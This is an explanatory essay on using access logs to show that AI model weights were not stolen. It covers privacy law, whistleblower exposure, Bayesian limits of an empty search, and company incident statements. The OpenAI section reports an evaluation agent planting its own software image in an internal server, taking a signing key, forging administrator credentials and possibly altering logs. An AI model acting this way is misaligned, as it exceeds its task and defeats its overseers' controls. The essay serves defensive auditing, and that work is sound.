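The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications, but employers use two exceptions: one party to the communication can consent, and the provider of a communications service can intercept messages where necessary to run the service or protect its property. A storage log raises little difficulty because it records that a read happened, not the contents of anyone's messages. But a session recording might capture an employee's chat with someone outside the company. California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, generally requires everyone in a confidential communication to consent, so the employee's consent may not be enough.

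New York requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice and get a written or electronic acknowledgment. The state exempts tools that manage the type or volume of traffic, don't target an individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the system. This exemption would probably cover a total of outgoing bytes but not a recording of one engineer's session.

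California's privacy act has fully covered employees since January 2023. Large employers must tell staff what kinds of data they collect and how long they intend to keep each kind, or how they will decide. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, but the employer can refuse to delete what it reasonably needs for security, so it could refuse to erase the log entry of an engineer who copied the weights. Regulations that took effect on January 1, 2026 also require companies to assess the risks of some automated processing, which can include drawing conclusions about employees from systematic observation. This may cover software that scores engineers for suspicious behavior.

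The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union, and bars employers from spying on them. In 2022 the labor board's general counsel proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, but the Act still applies. A list of reads from weight storage would reveal almost nothing about organizing, but a recording of an employee's chat window could reveal a lot.

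### Logs that could expose a whistleblower

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that the developer turned off read logging one night in March. The engineer probably learned this from the history of logging settings. If the system recorded who viewed that history and only four people had, the developer would have only four likely suspects.

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed federal protection. These rules don't stop logs from identifying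 the person who makes a report, and a form on the company's network is not anonymous if the company records who opens it.

The developer can stop recording the contents of traffic to reporting channels and regulators' websites. The French regulator recommends something similar for web filters, which can decrypt traffic to inspect it. According to Mondaq, companies should exempt banking, healthcare and public-service sites from decryption. A thief could try to send data through an exempt site, but the developer can still count the bytes sent. A report to a regulator might be a few megabytes and the model is 2 terabytes, so the count would help detect a copy of the model, though a stolen password would be too small to notice.

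Searches of the logs also need controls. A manager looking for the source of a leak should need a second person's approval, and each search should leave an entry that the outside reviewer can read. The reviewer's own requests can also expose a source. If a reviewer speaks to someone in private and then asks for the logs from one hour in March, the staff running the query may guess why. Asking for the same data for every night of the year would reveal less.

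### Sending the records to an outside reviewer

Staff who have agreed to logging, or know about it, may not expect outsiders to read the logs. The CNIL warns that using logs for anything other than security may be misuse. A review of possible weight theft is a security purpose, but the developer should name outside reviewers in its notice to staff before the claim period begins. The reviewer's contract should also forbid using the logs for any other purpose.

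Replacing names with labels helps legally as well as practically. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where an EU banking agency had given the accounting firm Deloitte comments with codes in place of names. The court held that such data is not always personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. But the agency could identify the people, so it still had a duty to tell them about the recipient. A reviewer who sees only "person 12" may have fewer legal duties, but the developer keeps all of its own.

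Replacing names with labels protects staff less well in a small group, such as the low tens of people that some of RAND's experts recommended. If a log shows that person 12 signs in from Berlin and was away for two weeks in August, a reviewer might identify them from a holiday photograph.

Sending Brandt's entries to a reviewer in the United States is an international transfer under the GDPR, and so is letting that reviewer query them remotely. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework permits transfers to American organizations that join it, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, subject to appeal. Members must be under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation, which generally excludes nonprofits, so a nonprofit such as METR would probably have to sign contract terms that the European Commission has approved. The reviewer could also travel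 to Berlin and study the entries there.

### What the remedies cost the evidence

Labels work best if someone who neither runs the logs nor manages the staff, such as an outside law firm, holds the list linking labels to names (the key). The reviewer should receive a hash of the key when the developer creates it, so that nobody can later swap person 12 with person 30 without detection. The developer needs to add a long random number to the key before hashing it. Otherwise a reviewer with a staff list could guess the key, because there are only 3.6 million ways to assign ten labels to ten people, and a laptop could test them all in seconds.

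Suppose a log uses labels instead of names, and 388 of the 400 times staff opened a weight file match an approved request. The reviewer then needs names for at most the other 12. The requests must use the same labels as the log, or the reviewer won't notice when someone approved their own request. The main drawback of labels is that the reviewer can't apply outside knowledge, such as that an engineer left for a competitor a week after opening a file. The developer can add each person's team and departure date to the label, but each detail makes the person easier to identify.

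Limiting detailed logging to the systems that hold weights exempts most staff from it, but the reviewer can no longer track a copy once it moves to another system, such as Microsoft's debugging environment. The developer should therefore extend the logging to any machine that receives a checkpoint or memory dump, until someone deletes the file.

In staged disclosure, the reviewer first sees settings and totals, then labeled entries, and finally the names and recordings for accesses that remain unexplained. This exposes few people, but a theft that looks normal at one stage never reaches the next. For example, the insider who copied 40 files a week would hardly change the totals. The reviewer should therefore get every labeled entry at the second stage, not just the ones the developer finds suspicious. A random sample of recordings adds little protection, since opening 60 of 600 recordings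 gives a 10% chance of including a particular session.

Written agreements with staff or a works council can settle these questions in advance. A thief could also learn about the logging from these agreements, so they should describe the kinds of records and the retention periods but leave out alert thresholds. They can permit planted accesses without giving the dates. The reviewer should look for promises that would block an investigation, such as a ban on using logs to examine an individual's conduct, and ask for an exception for suspected theft.

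Sometimes the developer won't get permission for the logging it needs. If the Berlin works council refuses session recording, the developer can stop staff there from opening sessions on machines that hold weights. The privacy rules that restrict what it may record about Brandt don't require it to give Brandt access to the model.

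## What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose the developer has settled the privacy questions, and the reviewer has searched its logs and found no unauthorized access. (Leave aside the unapproved copy from March in the earlier example.) The reviewer could report this result in two ways:

- "We found no evidence that anyone accessed the weights without authorization."
- "We have evidence that nobody accessed the weights without authorization."

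A developer that kept no logs at all could truthfully say it found no evidence that its weights were stolen. To say there is evidence that they were not stolen, it needs a record that would probably have shown the access if it had happened. Readers easily confuse the two claims, so the reviewer has to tell them how likely the search was to find a theft if there had been one.

### How far an empty search lowers the probability

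Let *p* be the prior probability of a theft, meaning the probability before anyone searches, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find a theft if there had been one. The values of *p* and *d* below are invented.

Imagine 1,000 developers in the same position, with *p* at 2%, so that 20 of them have had their weights stolen. If *d* is 0.9, the searches find 18 of the thefts and miss two. The other 980 searches find nothing because no theft occurred. That makes 982 empty searches, two of which missed a theft, so the probability of theft after an empty search is about 0.2%. If *d* is only 0.2, the searches find four thefts and miss 16. The probability is then 16 out of 996, or 1.6%, only slightly below the 2% before the search.

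In general, a theft happens and the search misses it with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The search finds a theft with probability *pd*, so it comes up empty with probability 1 − *pd*. Dividing the first by the last gives

probability of theft after an empty search = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. If *d* is zero, the result is *p*, so the search provided no evidence. If *d* is above zero, an empty search is some evidence, though possibly very little, that there was no theft.

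The formula ignores false alarms, which is reasonable if the reviewer investigates each alarm until it has an innocent explanation. But a reviewer who accepts explanations too readily will also explain away real thefts, which lowers *d*.

### Estimating *d* for the example developer

To estimate *d*, the reviewer can sort the ten routes into three groups and guess how often thieves would use each group. Coverage is the share of accesses through those routes that the logs would record.

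| Routes | Share of thefts | Coverage | Share × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying stored files in the developer's own accounts | 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Taking a working copy from a machine's disk or memory | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Using the cloud partner's copy, a cloud employee's access or a stolen drive | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| All routes | 100% | | 0.71 |

The total, 0.71, is the *r* of the first section. Suppose 90% of those records still exist, and nobody has altered any of them. The reviewer also has to recognize the theft among millions of ordinary entries. If the chance of that is 0.8, then

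*d* = 0.71 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

Although the logs in this example are fairly good, an empty search of them only halves the probability of theft, from 2% to about 1.0%.

Even that assumes the thief doesn't know which routes have poor logs. A thief who knows will choose a route from the third group, where *d* is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.07. An empty search then lowers the probability only to about 1.9%.

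### Objections to the calculation

The prior probability that someone has stolen a model's weights is a guess, because undetected thefts are never counted. A developer might think 0.5% a year is realistic, while a regulator worried about foreign intelligence services might start at 10%.

They can still agree on the value of the search. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a theft divided by the probability of no theft:

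odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − *d*).

With *d* at 0.51, an empty search cuts the odds of theft by about half, whatever the starting odds. The developer's estimate falls from 0.5% to about 0.25%, and the regulator's from 10% to about 5%. The reviewer can therefore report an estimate of *d* and let readers supply their own prior. Readers should change that prior when circumstances change. If somebody offers the model for sale and the reviewer thinks the offer has a 50% chance of being real, the same empty search leaves a 33% probability of theft.

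**The factors depend on each other.** The reviewer can multiply the three numbers only if each is measured among the cases that passed the previous step. The 0.8 for recognition has to cover thefts by every route, counting only those that the system recorded and whose records still exist. Suppose the reviewer measured it only on downloads from main storage, which are the easiest to recognize, and the true figure for the other two groups is 0.3. Then the correct value of *d* is 0.45 instead of 0.51.

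The same mistake makes repeated searches look better than they are. Suppose half of all thieves are careless and half are careful, and a search finds 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. One search then has a *d* of 0.5. If two teams each search and find nothing, a developer might claim a combined *d* of 0.75. The correct figure is 0.59, because the second team will probably miss the same careful thieves as the first. To improve on this, the second team should search a different kind of record.

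The most serious of the three objections is that skilled attackers can look like authorized users. Elastic points out that after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, an attacker's commands may look like the activity of a legitimate service account. If the reviewer can't tell the two apart, even a complete and unaltered log won't help them find the attacker.

Hugging Face's own investigation shows that a simple search can miss most of the stolen data recorded in the logs. The agents had split, scrambled and compressed the passwords and keys they stole before sending them out. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of these secrets, and the investigators recovered four times as many once they had reproduced the agents' encryption key. Elastic lists leaving encryption keys behind as one of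 the agents' mistakes, which a careful thief might avoid.

Recovering passwords from scrambled traffic is a different task from spotting a theft in a storage log, so the 25% doesn't carry over directly. But if the example reviewer's recognition rate were 0.25 instead of 0.8, *d* would be 0.16 and the probability of theft would fall only to 1.7%. Matching reads to approved jobs would help the reviewer recognize a theft, except one by an insider like the one who copied 40 files a week.

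### Which gap matters most

These objections mean nobody should quote the 1.0% as a measured risk. The calculation is more useful for comparing improvements. The table shows what happens if the developer raises one factor to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Improvement | *d* for an average thief | Probability of theft | *d* for a thief who picks the worst route | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
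| None | 0.51 | 1.0% | 0.07 | 1.9% |
| Coverage of stored files | 0.53 | 0.9% | 0.07 | 1.9% |
| Coverage of machines' disks and memory | 0.60 | 0.8% | 0.07 | 1.9% |
| Coverage of partner, cloud staff and drives | 0.61 | 0.8% | 0.36 | 1.3% |
| Retention | 0.57 | 0.9% | 0.08 | 1.8% |
| Recognition | 0.64 | 0.7% | 0.09 | 1.8% |

The developer would probably be most inclined to spend its money on the storage log, since its engineers know it well and can improve it without asking anyone, but spending there would help least. Against an average thief, it would help most to improve recognition, for example with better rules for flagging suspicious reads. Against a thief who knows the logs, only covering the third group of routes makes much difference. Once the developer covers those, the thief's best option is to copy from a machine, and *d* rises to 0.36.

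The prior doesn't affect this ranking, but the guesses about routes do. If thieves used the third group 25% of the time and stored files 50% of the time, covering the third group would raise *d* to 0.61, while perfect recognition would raise it to only 0.56. The reviewer should therefore try a few sets of guesses. The storage log comes last under both sets of guesses used here.

### OpenAI and the substituted software image

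Companies rarely publish anything like *d*, but readers can often estimate how much a statement proves by asking where the evidence would have been. OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident contains a good example.

On July 9, an agent in OpenAI's hacking evaluation began trying to plant its own software image in the company's internal package server. It exploited a flaw that made the server save the image under a trusted image's name, so any job that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked, but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image".

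That could be a strong finding. A job that loaded the image should have left a request in the package server's log, and the machine that ran it may well have recorded the image's hash. But OpenAI's account of the substitution doesn't name the logs its staff searched or the dates those logs covered, so an outsider can't tell whether *d* was 0.95 or 0.2.

The package server's log is the less reliable of the two records. Agents obtained the server's signing key on July 13 and used it to forge administrator credentials, so they may have been able to alter that log. The machines' records are better evidence if OpenAI saved them before its responders reinstalled the software on machines they knew the agents had compromised. Reinstalling software can erase local records.

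To turn this into evidence that no job ran the image, OpenAI would have to report that it had searched for the image's hash on every machine that could have loaded it from July 9 until July 20, when OpenAI cut research jobs off from the server. It may have run such a search. The evaluation's results could also help, because the agent wanted its image to run on the machine it had been told to attack. If the image had run, the agent could have completed its task, so an unexplained success would be a clue that it did run.

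A second statement in the same report is weaker. The agents used a customer's account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI writes that it has not identified evidence of any effect on that company's systems beyond the account. Most evidence of such an effect would be in Organization 1's logs, and OpenAI doesn't mention having searched them. For Modal, another company whose service the agents used, OpenAI reports Modal's own confirmation that its platform was not compromised. Modal is in a better position than OpenAI to know this, but it also has more reason to want it to be true.

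### Two claims in one sentence from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) contains both kinds of claim in one sentence. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with the public models, datasets and apps on its site, and its software supply chain (the container images and packages it publishes) "was verified clean".

"Verified" suggests a test that the software could have failed. According to noze, Hugging Face's later review found that the published images and packages matched their expected hashes. *d* is therefore close to 1 for changes made after a package's release, provided the expected hashes came from somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

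Comparing hashes would not reveal malicious code added to a package before its release, because the expected hash would be computed with that code included. The agents had gained write access to some of Hugging Face's code repositories, so the company also had to check the code's history. Noze reports that it found no unauthorized commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes. However, OpenAI writes that on July 13 the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge their change, and triggered an automated workflow that ran their code. The branch was later deleted, and the change never reached a release.

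These accounts are compatible if Hugging Face's finding covers only changes that reached its published software. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the finding that way, saying that no unauthorized change "shipped". A developer could make a similar mistake by checking only the copies of its weights that still exist and reporting that no unauthorized copies had existed.

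The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* lost the distinction in the original sentence. It reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its models, datasets or software supply chain, which understates what the company claimed about the supply chain. With weights, a reader is more likely to overstate the claim by shortening "no evidence of access" to "no access".

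A reviewer checking for stolen weights can't use Hugging Face's best test, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. If the example developer showed that all 2,000 weight files still matched their original hashes, that would be excellent evidence that nobody had altered the model, but it wouldn't help the reviewer determine whether anyone had stolen it.

Another of Hugging Face's findings is closer to what the reviewer needs. The agents read an internal database, and noze reports that network traffic records ruled out bulk extraction from it. *Plain English* calls this a "bounded" finding, because some data could still have left. A few stolen passwords could have gone unnoticed, but a quick copy of a 2-terabyte model would probably have shown up in the records.

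### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to respond to a report that outsiders were using a model it had restricted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing, and had used it regularly since. The article relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

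An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The same article reports that the group that gained access found the model by guessing its web address.

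This was unauthorized use of a model, not theft of its weights. People can send questions to a model and read its answers without having its weights, and none of these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights.

Anthropic's statement about its core systems may have been accurate, but it didn't cover the reported access. If the group came in through a vendor, a search of Anthropic's core systems might find nothing even if Bloomberg's report was entirely true, so *d* could be close to zero for that route. The statement is still useful to someone worried that the group had also broken into Anthropic itself. How useful depends on how much Anthropic had searched by then, and it was still investigating.

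For the example developer, the equivalent gap is the cloud partner's copy of the weights. A finding of "no evidence of access to the developer's systems" would be true even if a thief had taken that copy, and most readers wouldn't notice that the copy wasn't covered. The finding therefore has to include a list of anything it doesn't cover.

### A weak finding and a strong one

Suppose the example developer deletes its storage logs after 90 days and gives the reviewer only an extract. An honest finding might read:

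> The reviewer found no evidence of unauthorized access to the weights of Model M between July 3 and September 30, 2026. The developer's claim starts on October 1, 2025, but its logs from before July 3, 2026 no longer exist. The reviewer searched a log extract prepared by the developer's staff for anyone reading or duplicating the 23 copies of the weights stored in the developer's own accounts. The reviewer reran the query once, but planted no test accesses and did not compare the log with any other record. The search excluded the disks and memory of machines that had loaded the model, the cloud partner's copy, access by cloud-provider staff, and stolen drives. The search would probably have missed a theft during the period of the developer's claim.

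The developer will most want to remove the last sentence. The finding is weak but not misleading. With the invented figures from before, *d* is 0.6 × 0.95 × (90/365) × 0.8, or about 0.11, so the probability of theft falls from 2% to 1.8%.

Now suppose the developer kept its logs all year, sent their hashes to the reviewer every minute, and allowed tests that its staff couldn't predict. The reviewer could then write:

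> The reviewer has evidence that nobody took the weights of Model M without authorization, by the routes listed here, between 00:00 UTC on October 1, 2025, and 24:00 UTC on September 30, 2026. The routes are reading, copying or restoring any of the 23 stored copies in the developer's own accounts, attaching a snapshot of one to another machine, and copying from the disk or memory of a machine that had loaded the model. The reviewer checked every entry in the original logs, which matched the hashes received during the year. The reviewer also planted 300 accesses to the stored copies and 30 on the machines, and the logs recorded them all. Sixty of these imitated theft by an authorized user, and analysts who did not know which ones they were recognized all 60. Automatic test reads of each stored copy every ten minutes revealed no gaps, and the encryption-key log and the totals of outgoing data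 contained nothing unexplained. The finding does not cover the cloud partner's copy, access by cloud-provider staff, stolen drives, any copy missing from List A, or two administrators who, working together, could have defeated both the logs and the tests. The reviewer estimates that this search had about a 90% chance of finding a theft by a listed route outside these exclusions, had one occurred.

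The 90% comes from the tests. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, the miss rate could be as high as 1% for stored files, 10% for machines and 5% for recognition. With the two groups of routes weighted by how often thieves use them, these rates give a *d* of about 0.92 for the routes listed. The tests don't cover kinds of theft that nobody thought to imitate, so the reviewer is right to round down to 90%.

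If the chance of detecting theft through the excluded routes is counted as zero, *d* is 0.78 overall, and finding nothing lowers the probability of theft from 2% to about 0.5%. About two-thirds of that 0.5% comes from the excluded routes, although thieves use them only 15% of the time. If a thief would have known the exclusions in advance and used those routes, the probability stays at 2%. To improve next year's finding, the developer should start by getting the cloud partner's logs.

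Each finding also needs a date, because the evidence can change. On July 30, three days after publishing its detailed timeline, Hugging Face corrected its description of an outside test system that the agents had used. If a 25th copy of the weights turns up, the reviewer should publish a dated correction and withdraw any part of the finding that depended on there being only 24.
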